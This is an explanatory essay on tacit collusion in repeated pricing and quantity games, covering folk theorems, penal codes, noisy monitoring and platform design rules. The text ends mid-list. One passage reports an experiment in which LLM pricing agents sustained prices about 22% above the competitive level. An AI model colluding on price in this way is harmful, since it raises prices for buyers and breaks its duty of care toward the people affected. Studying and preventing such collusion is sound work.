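# Tacit Collusion in Repeated Games and Whether Market Design Can Prevent It

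## How repeated dealing can keep prices high without an agreement

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms hold prices above the competitive level without any communication or agreement, because each expects a price cut to bring retaliation. Economists explain it with the theory of repeated games, in which players meet repeatedly and can base each choice on what the others did before. Competition authorities consider tacit collusion mostly when they review mergers, which leave fewer rivals in a market. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) sets out the basic theory for the European Commission with merger control in mind.

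The same theory bears on market design, the economists' term for choosing a market's rules. Online platforms, exchanges, auctioneers and regulators all set rules for the markets they run. It is an open question how far those rules can make collusion unprofitable.

### One round, and a known last round

In a simple pricing game, two firms sell the same good, each at a cost of 6 per unit, and set their prices simultaneously. Buyers go to the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both firms charge 10, either could charge 9.99 instead, take every customer and almost double its profit. The same incentive to undercut exists at any price above 6. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of prices at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone, is therefore for both to charge 6 and earn no profit. A single round of this game is called the stage game.

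Repeating the stage game does not help firms keep prices high if they know which round is the last, however many rounds there are. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly*, a set of lecture notes, explains this by backward induction. In the final round, firms have no future profits to protect, so they all price at cost. In the round before, they foresee this and know that restraint will earn no reward, so they price at cost there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. The argument requires a stage game with a single equilibrium, as this one has. Firms that reason this way can therefore collude only if their interaction has no known end.

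### The condition for a trigger strategy

If the firms compete repeatedly and indefinitely, each can follow a trigger strategy. Each firm charges the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, as long as every firm has always done so. If any firm charges a different price, they all price at cost from then on.

Whether the plan holds depends on how much the firms care about later profit. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient firm has a δ near 1. Let π be the monopoly profit of the whole market in one period, and let n sellers share it equally. A seller that keeps to the plan earns

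π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π/(n(1 − δ)).

A seller that cheats undercuts the others by a hair, collects practically all of π once, and earns nothing afterwards. Keeping to the plan is at least as good when π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The lowest δ that satisfies such a condition is the scheme's critical discount factor. Here it is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that an additional seller makes collusion harder to sustain because each firm has a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose and a larger part of the market to take from its rivals by undercutting them.

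The condition does not depend on the profit π, so collusion is no harder in a large market than in a small one, and a price slightly above cost is no easier to sustain than the monopoly price. Firms can sustain any price up to the monopoly price if δ is above the threshold, but no price above cost if it is below. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that this all-or-nothing result is specific to the simple model. More generally, firms with intermediate patience can sustain some increase in price, but not the full monopoly price.

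The firms must also be willing to carry out the threat of a price war. Game theorists therefore require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by departing from its strategy after any history, including one in which somebody has already cheated. The trigger strategy meets this requirement because a firm whose rivals will price at cost for ever can do no better than to price at cost itself. A threat to sell below cost for ever would not meet it, since the firm making the threat would rather sell nothing.

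To check that no player can gain by departing from a plan, it is enough to check departures that last one period, after which the player returns to the plan. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) restates the resulting test, which goes back to the economist Dilip Abreu: at every point, including the middle of a punishment, the gain from deviating must not exceed the loss from the punishment that follows.

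For schemes that punish with the same profit in every later period, the test takes a convenient form. Call a firm's profit per period πC while collusion lasts, πD in the period when it deviates, and πP during the punishment. Collusion holds if πC/(1 − δ) ≥ πD + δπP/(1 − δ), and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πP).

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this version for a market with two sellers. Setting πD = π, πC = π/n and πP = 0 gives 1 − 1/n again.

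A market's rules might change each of the three profits. A rule that sends extra buyers to whoever cuts a price raises πD. Admitting more sellers lowers πC, because the same total profit is split among more firms. Protecting a firm from retaliation in the period after it cuts its price raises πP. All three changes raise the critical discount factor, so firms must be more patient to sustain collusion.

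### What goes into the discount factor

In this theory, a firm's patience depends partly on the interest rate. A firm that faces no risk and can borrow and lend at an interest rate R per period has δ = 1/(1 + R). The condition for n sellers then becomes R ≤ 1/(n − 1), so two sellers can collude at any interest rate up to 100% per period, three at up to 50%, and ten at up to about 11%. If a period is a year, ordinary interest rates are well below all of these limits, so the obstacles to collusion in this model have to come from something other than interest rates.

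The longer the time between rounds, the more interest accrues before rivals retaliate, and the more heavily sellers discount that retaliation. Sellers who can answer each other's price cuts within a day discount retaliation far less than sellers who meet once a year.

Collusion is also harder to sustain when the market may close. If the market closes for good after each period with probability α, a firm weights next period's profit by δ(1 − α). At a yearly interest rate of 5%, δ is about 0.95, and a 10% yearly chance of closure lowers the effective figure to about 0.86. Four sellers can still collude, since they need at least 0.75, but ten sellers need 0.9 and no longer can. Once the chance of closure reaches one half, even two sellers cannot collude, however low the interest rate.

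Experimenters cannot run a game forever, so they can use the chance of another round in place of a discount factor. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) had two firms choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, with a 95% chance of another round after each one, which is high enough to make tacit collusion a subgame perfect equilibrium. Keppo and colleagues set patience more directly, by writing the discount factor into the instructions of pricing agents built on a large language model. Pairs told to use 0.95 ended on average 22% above the one-shot equilibrium price over ten runs, while pairs told to use 0 ended at that price. The direction of this result matches the theory, but the experiment did not try to identify the agents' reasoning, and the model's training data presumably included textbooks that explain the theory.

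### Two firms choosing quantities

The pricing game is an extreme case because competition leaves the firms with no profit. A milder game, named after the nineteenth-century economist Cournot, is often more useful. Two firms choose quantities q₁ and q₂, produce them at no cost, and sell them at the price 1 − Q, where Q = q₁ + q₂. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.15/6.207 Networks Problem Set #9* works through this example.

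If the firms collude, they maximise joint profit, Q(1 − Q). The best total output is 1/2, which sells at a price of 1/2 and yields a joint profit of 1/4. Each firm produces 1/4 and earns 1/8.

In a single round, firm 1 takes q₂ as given and maximises its profit, q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), by producing (1 − q₂)/2. Firm 2 does the same with q₁ taken as given, and both outputs are best responses only when each firm produces 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9. This price is the competitive benchmark for collusion in this example, and it is well above the cost of zero.

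Finally, suppose one firm produces its collusive quantity of 1/4 and the other cheats. The cheating firm's best reply is (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8. Total output rises to 5/8, the price falls to 3/8, and the cheating firm earns 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64.

If cheating leads both firms to produce 1/3 for ever, the critical discount factor is

(9/64 − 1/8)/(9/64 − 1/9) = (1/64)/(17/576) = 9/17,

or about 0.53. Cheating gains a firm 1/64 once and costs it 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72 in every later period. The one-off gain is only slightly larger than a single period's loss, so moderate patience is enough to deter it.

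The threshold rises with the number of firms, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on implicit cartels, shows that it approaches 1. It rises more slowly than in the pricing game. Four firms choosing quantities need a δ of about 0.61 and ten need about 0.75, compared with 0.75 and 0.9 for firms choosing prices. With only two firms, the threshold is higher for those choosing quantities, at 0.53 compared with 0.5. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007), the published version of the Commission report, explains why there is no general ranking. A firm that expands its output gains less than one that undercuts on price, but it also suffers less from retaliation because it can adjust its own output to limit the damage.

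The threshold of 9/17 applies to the simple trigger strategy, and harsher punishments can sustain collusion at a lower δ. In a variant from the same problem set, any departure leads both firms to produce 3/8 for one period before they settle at 1/3. The price drops to 1/4 during that period and each firm earns 3/32, less than in the one-shot equilibrium. A firm that refuses to take part in the punishment triggers another period of it, which is enough to make the firm comply if δ is at least 9/40. Under this threat, the collusive output holds from a δ of about 0.39. A market operator who raised the simple trigger strategy's threshold above the firms' actual patience would therefore not have ruled out collusion, since a harsher scheme might still work. Harsher punishments cannot lower the threshold in the pricing game, because its price war already reduces profits to zero and a firm can always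 secure zero by selling nothing.

### Tacit and explicit collusion

These calculations do not require the firms to talk to each other. The same incentives apply to a cartel whose members do talk, since they are also tempted to cheat and cannot ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement. In *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) define explicit collusion as an agreement among competitors that relies on communication or payments between them to suppress rivalry.

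Collusion can be split into two stages, starting a scheme and running it. Tacit collusion in the strict sense involves no communication at either stage. Firms that talk once to settle the plan, and then only watch each other's prices, fall in between. Economists would usually call this explicit collusion, while lawyers are likely to call it a "tacit agreement". Confusingly, some economists also call a scheme tacit if firms communicate to start it but not to run it.

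High profits alone do not show that firms are colluding. In the quantity example, both firms charge more than cost even in a single round, when they have no future profits to protect. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports high profits in several simulated power markets, which supported a finding of tacit collusion in some cases but not necessarily in others. Tacit collusion is defined by retaliation, so better evidence is how rivals respond after a firm cuts its price.

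### The levers of market design

A market operator can rarely change how patient traders are. It can change the game they play, and the levers fall under four headings.

- What the operator discloses. Retaliation requires that somebody notice the price cut. If rivals noticed only half of all departures in the quantity example, a formula that Keppo and colleagues derive for imperfect detection would put the threshold at 9/13, about 0.69, instead of 9/17.
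- How often trade takes place. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion, a case that Ivaldi and colleagues take from the economist F. M. Scherer. Bulk buying makes each contract more tempting to win and postpones the next chance to retaliate.
- How prices are set. In an open auction bidders watch each other in real time, whereas sealed bids reveal less, unless the auctioneer publishes them afterwards. Even the form of a bid can matter. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes how bidders in US auctions of radio spectrum wrote licence numbers into the last digits of their bids, to propose a division of the market or threaten a rival, until the regulator changed the rules.
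- Who is shown to buyers. The seller in the "buy box" on Amazon's marketplace may receive 80% or more of the demand for a product, according to Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*. They study price-directed prominence, a rule that shows buyers only the cheapest sellers. When it shows just one, a price-cutter takes the whole market even if the products differ, and the threshold for full collusion is again 1 − 1/n.

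Entry affects the same condition, though an operator does not always control who enters. Ivaldi and colleagues extend the two-seller pricing game by adding a newcomer who enters in any later period with probability μ and sells at cost. The threshold rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − μ) because the incumbents have less expected future profit to protect.

### Three views of what the rules can achieve

Economists disagree about how much these levers can accomplish, and the disagreement is partly about where the difficulty of colluding lies.

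One view is that patient traders can collude under almost any rules. This view rests on the folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in a general form in 1986. Under the theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the worst payoff the others can force on them.

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), however, argue in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* that a platform's choice of which sellers to show buyers can have strong benefits "even when sellers are infinitely patient".

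Green and colleagues argue that the main obstacle comes earlier, when firms try to reach an understanding at all. The folk theorem describes schemes that firms could run once they had settled on one, but it does not explain how they would settle on one without talking.

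## The view that patient traders can collude under almost any rules

This view rests on the folk theorems, which are results about what players can achieve when they meet repeatedly. They are called folk theorems because game theorists in the 1950s knew the earliest version before anyone had published it. Later versions cover players who discount the future and carry out only threats that serve their own interest, and some also cover players who cannot see exactly what their rivals did.

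### Punishment by the one-shot equilibrium

In 1971, James Friedman proved a simple folk theorem for players who discount the future. If an outcome gives every player more than some equilibrium of the stage game would, players who are patient enough can sustain it in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) restates the proof, which uses a general form of the trigger strategy. The players keep to the chosen outcome until one of them deviates, and from then on they play the one-shot equilibrium. The critical discount factor is again (πD − πC)/(πD − πP). As long as the collusive profit πC is larger than the punishment profit πP, the numerator is smaller than the denominator, so the critical discount factor is below 1 however large the profit from deviating, πD, is.

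Friedman's theorem cannot support some outcomes, and Fudenberg and Maskin mention the Stackelberg outcome as an example. Suppose two firms choose quantities and sell at a price of 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm earns 1/9. In the Stackelberg outcome, firm 1 always produces 1/2 and firm 2 always produces 1/4, as they would if firm 1 could commit to its output first. The price is then 1/4, and the firms earn 1/8 and 1/16. Firm 2 earns less than 1/9, so the threat of a return to the one-shot equilibrium does not deter it from deviating.

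### Punishment down to the minmax payoff

Firms can often threaten a rival with a lower payoff than it earns in the one-shot equilibrium. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as possible. In the quantity game it is zero, because a rival that produces 1 drives the price to zero, its minimum, whatever the other firm does. In the pricing game it is also zero, because a rival can price at cost.

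No equilibrium can give a player less than its minmax payoff, since the player could do better by playing its best response in every round. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that this is almost the only limit. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff. Feasible payoffs include averages across outcomes, which the players can produce by alternating between outcomes or following a public coin toss. In the quantity game, the firms can therefore sustain almost any division of the monopoly profit of 1/4, including one that leaves a firm with almost nothing.

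The hard part of the proof is making the threats credible. Holding a rival to its minmax payoff can hurt the punisher too, so the punisher needs a reason to go through with it. One idea is to punish anyone who refuses to punish, then anyone who refuses to punish the refuser, and so on. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, used this idea for players who do not discount the future at all. Fudenberg and Maskin show that it can fail with discounting. In their example, the punisher loses 2 in every round of punishment while the victim gets 0. Each further layer of threats has to be harsher than the one before, and adding rounds of punishment eventually stops making a threat much harsher because distant rounds count for so little.

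For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin replace the layers with a single punishment. After any deviation, both players minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original outcome. If either deviates during the punishment, the count starts again. That player gets at most its minmax payoff in that round, because its rival is already minmaxing it, and it delays the return to the original outcome. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from cheating, but short enough that completing it is better than receiving the minmax payoff forever. When δ is near 1, some length always meets both requirements.

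With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that minmaxes everybody at once. The proof then uses rewards:

1. Everyone plays the chosen outcome until some player j deviates.
2. The others minmax j for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Everyone moves permanently to an outcome that is a little worse for j than the original, and in which each of the others gets slightly more than it would have got had it been the one punished.

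Any player who deviates along the way becomes the new target. Punishing lowers a player's payoff by a limited amount for a limited number of rounds, whereas the reward for doing so lasts forever, so sufficiently patient players will punish.

These rewards are possible only if the players can raise the punishers' payoffs without raising the deviator's. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee this by assuming that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

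They also give an example in which both the assumption and the theorem fail. Three players each choose one of two actions, and all three receive 1 if they all choose alike and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions from each other, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are, because the others cannot punish a player without hurting themselves equally. In any round, even if the players choose at random, at least two of them must each put a probability of one half or more on the same action. The remaining player can choose that action too and get at least 1/4. Now let a be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium. A player who takes 1/4 today and then faces the worst possible future gets (1 − δ)/4 + δa. This must not exceed a, so a is at least 1/4.

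Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, found that a weaker condition is enough. It requires that no two players have equivalent payoffs, where one player's payoff always equals a fixed amount plus a positive multiple of the other's. Competing sellers easily meet this condition, because a customer who switches sellers raises one seller's profit and lowers the other's.

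### Abreu's penal codes

The folk theorems apply when δ is close to 1. At a given δ, the most collusion that firms can sustain depends on the harshest punishment they would actually carry out. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that firms can reach this limit without complicated punishments. A simple penal code for n players consists of n + 1 paths, or sequences of actions, with one for normal times and one to punish each player. Whenever a player deviates, its punishment starts from the beginning, regardless of what it did or when. Any outcome path of a subgame perfect equilibrium in which players do not randomise is also the outcome of some simple penal code.

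For such a code, it is again enough to check deviations that last one period. To see why, suppose that some elaborate series of deviations did pay. Discounting makes the distant future almost worthless, so the player could drop every deviation after some late date and still come out ahead. If the last remaining deviation does not pay on its own, the player can drop that as well. Repeating this step removes the whole series, unless one of the deviations pays by itself. For each player and each point on each path, the test is therefore

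gain from deviating now ≤ δ × (value of continuing on the path − value of own punishment),

with both values counted from the next period.

In the quantity game, suppose both firms normally produce 1/4 and earn 1/8 each. After any deviation, both produce 5/12 for one period and then go back to 1/4. During the punishment, total output is 5/6, the price is 1/6 and each firm earns 5/12 × 1/6 = 5/72.

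A firm that cheats in normal times still gains 1/64. In the next period it earns 5/72 instead of 9/72, a loss of 1/18. Cheating does not increase the firm's total profit if 1/64 ≤ δ/18, which means δ ≥ 9/32.

The firms must also be willing to carry out the punishment. When its rival produces 5/12, a firm's best reply is (1 − 5/12)/2 = 7/24, which earns (7/24)² = 49/576. Producing 5/12 earns 40/576, so refusing gains 9/576, which is again 1/64. Refusal restarts the punishment, and the firm earns 5/72 in the next period instead of 1/8, so the condition is again δ ≥ 9/32.

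One period of punishment followed by a return to collusion, which economists call a stick-and-carrot strategy, thus lowers the critical discount factor from 9/17 (about 0.53) to 9/32 (about 0.28). Because firms expect collusion to resume soon, they accept a punishment they would otherwise refuse.

The firms can collude at a still lower δ if they can punish cheating by flooding the market. If each produces 3/4 for one period, the price is zero and neither earns anything. A firm that refuses can produce 1/8 instead, sell at 1/8 and gain 1/64, but it then loses 1/8 in the next period. Cheating on the collusive output also gains 1/64 and loses 1/8 a period later, so deterring either requires δ ≥ 1/8. This result assumes that production is free. The thresholds for the collusive output are as follows.

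| What both firms do after a deviation | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| Produce 1/3 for ever | 0.53 |
| Produce 3/8 for one period, then 1/3 for ever | 0.39 |
| Produce 5/12 for one period, then 1/4 again | 0.28 |
| Produce 3/4 for one period, then 1/4 again | 0.125 |

Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) show that stick-and-carrot punishments also work in a broad class of games where conditions can change over time and players can make voluntary payments to each other. At any discount factor, these punishments are enough to reach every payoff that players can sustain by conditioning on public information.

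### Noisy signals

In all of these schemes, firms see what their rivals did. Real firms often see something less exact, such as a market price that also moves with demand. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the folk theorem to players who see only a public signal that depends partly on chance.

Wolitzky (2024) explains the idea in *Lectures 5—6*, a set of MIT lecture slides, with an example of two partners who each choose to work or shirk. Working corresponds to holding back output in a cartel, and shirking to cheating. Each partner gets 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one shirks, the shirker gets 3 and the other gets −1. The partners see only whether the joint result is good or bad. It is good with probability p if both work, and with the lower probability q if one shirks.

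Suppose the partners always act alike, so that a bad result can lead only to a punishment that hurts both. Their best average payoff is then

2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, this is about 1.67. The partners can reach it once δ is at least 2/3, but greater patience does not raise it. More patient partners need to punish less often, but each punishment destroys more of their profit. Results are sometimes bad even when both partners work, so the partners regularly destroy some of their own future profit.

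Now suppose each partner produces a separate public result, which is good with probability 0.9 if that partner works and 0.6 if it shirks. A partner with a bad result pays the other 1/(0.9 − 0.6), or about 3.33. Shirking saves a partner 1 but raises its chance of paying by 0.3, which costs it 1 on average, so it has no reason to shirk. The payments cancel out over time, so each partner gets the full 2. If either refuses to pay, both shirk for ever, so sufficiently patient partners pay. Firms that cannot pay each other in cash can transfer profit through future play instead, for example by giving up market share, and as δ approaches 1 this works as well as money.

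The signals must therefore show who deviated. For any two players, no deviation by one may produce the same pattern of signals as a deviation by the other. A sufficient condition can be stated using a table that gives the probability of every signal for each of player i's possible actions, one row per action, followed by the same for player j. If the players have |Ai| and |Aj| actions, the table must have rank |Ai| + |Aj| − 1, the highest possible. One row is always redundant because both halves include the case in which neither player deviates. Two players with two actions each therefore need at least three possible signals to meet this condition, so a signal that is only good or bad is not enough.

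This restriction is weaker than it may seem. According to yyasuda's 2010 memo on the theorem, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)*, almost every game has a suitable combination of actions if the number of possible public outcomes is at least the combined number of actions available to any two players. Players can then sustain any outcome better than a one-shot equilibrium. Sustaining outcomes all the way down to minmax requires signals that also distinguish each player's own actions from one another. Levin (2006) explains in *Repeated Games II* that noise sets off price wars in some cartel models because those models restrict the strategies firms may use.

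The proof uses sets of payoffs. Each round, the players receive today's payoff and a promise of future payoffs, and the promise depends on the signal. A set of payoffs is self-generating if the players can produce each payoff in it from some action today and promises that are also in the set. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff, because the players can keep each promise by making further promises from the same set.

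Fudenberg and colleagues show that, when δ is near 1, any smooth region strictly inside the set of feasible payoffs above minmax is self-generating. The hard cases are on the edge of the region, where promises cannot move outwards. They have to move along the edge instead, which takes future profit from one player and gives it to another, so the players need to know who deviated. A single round counts for only a fraction 1 − δ of the total, so promises need to move by only about that much. A smooth edge is almost straight over short distances, which leaves room for sideways movements of about √(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9999, ignoring constants, promises need to move by 0.0001 and have room to move by 0.01.

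Folk theorems are much harder to prove when each firm sees only a private signal. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, reports that researchers have nevertheless proved them for very general forms of private monitoring. Many of these proofs use strategies that keep each player indifferent between cooperating and cheating, and Wolitzky considers it debatable whether such strategies are realistic.

### When the last period is known

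Backward induction from a known last round rules out collusion only if the stage game has a single equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that under weak conditions the players in a long enough finite game can come close to any feasible payoff above minmax. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, restated their conditions. The stage game must meet Fudenberg and Maskin's dimension condition and have at least two equilibria with different payoffs for each player. The players can then use the better equilibrium as a reward in the closing rounds and the worse one as a punishment.

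A small change to the pricing game meets these conditions. Suppose two firms with a cost of 6 can charge only whole-number prices, and buyers want one unit per round and will pay up to 10. There is still an equilibrium in which both firms charge 6, but there is now another in which both charge 7. Each firm then earns 0.5, and neither can gain by dropping to 6 or by charging more.

If the firms play 100 rounds, they can plan to charge 10 for the first 97 and 7 for the last three. If either firm departs from the plan, both charge 6 until the end. The most tempting time to cheat is round 97. A firm that charges 9 in that round earns 3 instead of 2, but it loses 0.5 in each of the three remaining rounds, or 1.5 in total without discounting. Neither firm gains by cheating in the last three rounds, because both firms charging 7 is already an equilibrium.

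If prices can vary continuously, the only equilibrium is to price at cost, and this scheme fails. The prisoner's dilemma also has a single equilibrium, because each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. In equilibrium, the players betray each other in every round if the last round is fixed. But Fudenberg and Maskin observe that anecdotes and experiments both suggest people often cooperate when the number of rounds is large but finite.

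Their explanation relies on a little doubt about the other player. Suppose each firm in the original pricing game thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival follows a fixed rule of charging 10 as long as everyone has done so, and 6 otherwise. Undercutting this rival earns a firm at most 4, once. Continuing to charge 10 earns 2 in every remaining round if the rival follows the rule, and at worst earns nothing if it does not. With r rounds left, continuing to charge 10 is therefore worth at least 0.01 × 2r, which exceeds 4 when r is more than 200. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which both firms charge 10 until about 200 rounds from the end, even if neither actually follows the fixed rule. In a game of 10,000 rounds, that is 98% of the time. The explanation is too flexible, since a theorist can support a different outcome by assuming a different fixed rule.

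### What follows for market design

A rule that makes cheating more profitable cannot raise the critical discount factor to 1, as long as firms earn more when colluding than when being punished. So sufficiently patient firms can still collude.

Suppose the operator of the quantity game pays a bonus of 1/4, a monopolist's profit for one period, to any firm that produces more than its collusive output. Cheating now gains a firm 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64. If the firms then return permanently to the one-shot equilibrium, the cheater still loses 1/72 in every later period. The minimum discount factor that sustains collusion rises from 0.53 to 153/161, or about 0.95.

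Firms that set their output daily and face a yearly interest rate of 5% have a δ of about 0.9999, so they can still collude. Stopping them would take a bonus worth more than 400 days of the whole market's monopoly profit. Harsher punishments would raise the required bonus further.

Firms that are patient enough can also collude almost as profitably when the operator gives them less precise information, provided the remaining public signals still distinguish one firm's deviations from another's. A fixed closing date may not prevent collusion either. On this view, most changes an operator can make affect only how patient firms have to be to collude.

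### Renegotiation

One objection is that the firms may not carry out their punishments. Suppose firm 1 cheats in the quantity game and both firms are now due to produce 5/12 for a period. Each would earn 5/72 during the punishment but 1/8 if they skipped it, so both would prefer to skip it. If firm 1 expects this, the threat of punishment won't deter it from cheating. Subgame perfection does not rule this out, because it considers one player changing its plan at a time, not both agreeing to a new one. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (1993) studies this problem for games with a known end.

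A defender of the folk theorem can reply that renegotiation normally requires talking, which tacitly colluding firms do not do, so the objection weakens the theory of explicit cartels more than the theory of tacit collusion. This reply is only partly convincing, because firms could also forgive each other silently by returning to the high price.

A better answer is to choose a punishment that benefits the punisher. Suppose that after firm 1 cheats, it produces nothing for one period while firm 2 produces 1/2, and both then return to 1/4. Firm 2 earns 1/4 in that period, twice its usual profit, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. Its output of 1/2 is also the most profitable choice when firm 1 produces nothing. Firm 1 could earn 1/16 by producing 1/4 and selling at a price of 1/4, but this would restart the punishment and cost it 1/8 in the next period. It accepts the punishment if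 1/16 ≤ δ/8, or δ ≥ 1/2. Cheating in normal times gains 1/64 and costs δ/8, so it is also unprofitable when δ ≥ 1/2.

The threshold of 0.5 is slightly lower than the 0.53 required when the punishment is a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium. Total output stays at 1/2 throughout, so buyers would not see a price war. The firms together always earn the full monopoly profit, so no new agreement could make both better off.

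This scheme requires the firms to know who cheated, and the cheater has to accept a period without sales. Two firms seem unlikely to settle on such an arrangement without discussing it. Renegotiation therefore rules out some of the simpler ways of sustaining collusion in this example, but it does not rule out collusion altogether.

### A possibility, not a prediction

The folk theorems show that patient firms can collude, not that they will, because patience adds collusive equilibria without removing the competitive one. Modica (2025) gives the standard proof that playing the one-shot equilibrium in every round is always an equilibrium of the repeated game. If a firm's rivals will do the same thing tomorrow whatever it does today, it should choose its best response today.

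The theorems mean that the rules alone do not guarantee that firms won't collude. But they are of little help to an operator who wants to make collusion less common, because two rules might allow exactly the same outcomes for patient firms and still differ greatly in how often firms end up colluding.

A related criticism, from *Folk Theorems, Second Version*, is that equilibria with noisy signals often depend on players knowing the exact probability of each signal, which is unrealistic in most applications. In the partnership example, a payment of 3.33 deters shirking if shirking raises the chance of a bad result by 0.3. If it raises the chance by only 0.2, shirking adds only 0.67 to the expected payment, so it is profitable.

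The partners could protect themselves by choosing a larger payment. A payment of 10 would deter shirking whenever shirking raises the chance of a bad result by at least 0.1, though the partners would have to be more patient to be willing to pay it. More generally, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, give conditions for a folk theorem when players are unsure both of the payoffs and of how signals depend on actions. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers players who cannot fine-tune their promises about the future. It extends a folk theorem to noisy public signals in the special case where separate signals reflect each player's action. The theorem therefore applies in fewer markets when players don't know the details, but it still applies in some.

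### What the theorems hold fixed

The inference from the theorems to market design is weakest where it treats patience as unlimited. The theorems fix the stage game and the monitoring and let δ approach 1, whereas a market operator chooses the rules for firms whose patience is more or less given. A rule that raises the threshold for δ from 0.53 to 0.95 would not stop firms with a δ of 0.9999 from colluding. But a seller with a one-in-ten chance of leaving the market each day has an effective δ of at most 0.9, so two such sellers could not sustain collusion with the simple trigger strategy under that rule.

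The same applies to information. Wolitzky's *Lecture 8* describes a 2023 result by Sugaya and Wolitzky that compares the precision of monitoring with 1 − δ. If precision is small relative to 1 − δ, firms do almost the same as they would in a single round. If it is large relative to 1 − δ, a folk theorem holds. For any given δ below 1, an operator could therefore prevent collusion by making signals poor enough. The folk theorem obscures this because it holds precision fixed as patience grows, whereas in some markets the two change together.

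The folk theorems take the stage game as given, and this matters even for firms of unlimited patience. The theorems cover only outcomes that give each firm more than its minmax payoff, so a rule that left no such outcome with high prices would stop collusion at any δ. They also assume that the firms play the same game in every round. If a rule gives a seller an advantage in later periods for cutting its price today, demand depends on past prices, and the folk theorems for repeated games do not apply directly. Rivals in such a market may no longer be able to wipe out the price-cutter's gain in later periods.

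## The view that market rules can stop even very patient traders

A one-off bonus for price cuts cannot stop very patient firms from colluding, but a rule that guarantees the price-cutter a good income in later periods might. If the profit during punishment, πP, is as high as the collusive profit, πC, retaliation costs the price-cutter nothing, and patience no longer helps the firms collude.

Johnson and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. They study an online platform that decides which sellers buyers see. A simple rule that depends only on today's prices does not stop patient sellers from colluding, but in theory a rule that also depends on past prices does.

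### Showing buyers the cheapest sellers

In their model, n sellers offer similar but not identical products. All have the same cost per unit, c, which includes any fee to the platform. They set prices simultaneously in each period, see all past prices, and cannot charge less than zero. A buyer values product i at a − pᵢ plus a random term for personal taste, and values buying nothing at a₀ plus a similar random term. The parameter μ measures how much tastes vary. When μ is small, the products are close substitutes. The share of buyers who choose product i follows the standard logit formula,

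exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [Σ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)],

where the sum covers the products on display. Consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay, is μ times the logarithm of the expression in square brackets. It rises when prices fall and when buyers have more products to choose from.

Under price-directed prominence, the platform shows only the k cheapest sellers. If the sellers compete, at least k + 1 of them price at cost, because a seller left off the display could otherwise get shown by charging less. Buyers then pay less but have less choice. They gain on balance if the platform shows more than 1/e (about 37%) of the sellers.

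When the sellers collude, they all charge the price that maximises their joint profit, and the platform picks k of them at random to display in each period. If anyone cheats, they all price at cost for ever. Johnson and colleagues prove that the critical discount factor rises as k falls, because the cartel has less profit to share when fewer products are displayed, and a seller that undercuts it faces fewer rivals on the page. The critical discount factor reaches its maximum, the familiar 1 − 1/n, when the platform shows a single seller, so very patient sellers can still collude.

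If sellers still collude under the rule, hiding products harms buyers. The colluders lower their price a little when fewer products are on display, because a cheaper product then takes fewer sales from their other products. But consumer surplus at the collusive price p is μ log((p − c)/μ) + a₀, which rises with p, so hiding products lowers consumer surplus too.

The formulas give the following values for two sellers with a = 2, c = 1, a₀ = 0 and μ = 1/4.

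| | Price, both on display | Surplus, both on display | Price, one on display | Surplus, one on display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 1.47 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sellers fully collude | 1.93 | 0.33 | 1.80 | 0.29 |

### An advantage that lasts

The dynamic version of the rule rewards a price cut in later periods as well:

1. In the first period, the platform shows only the cheapest seller, which then holds an advantage in the next period.
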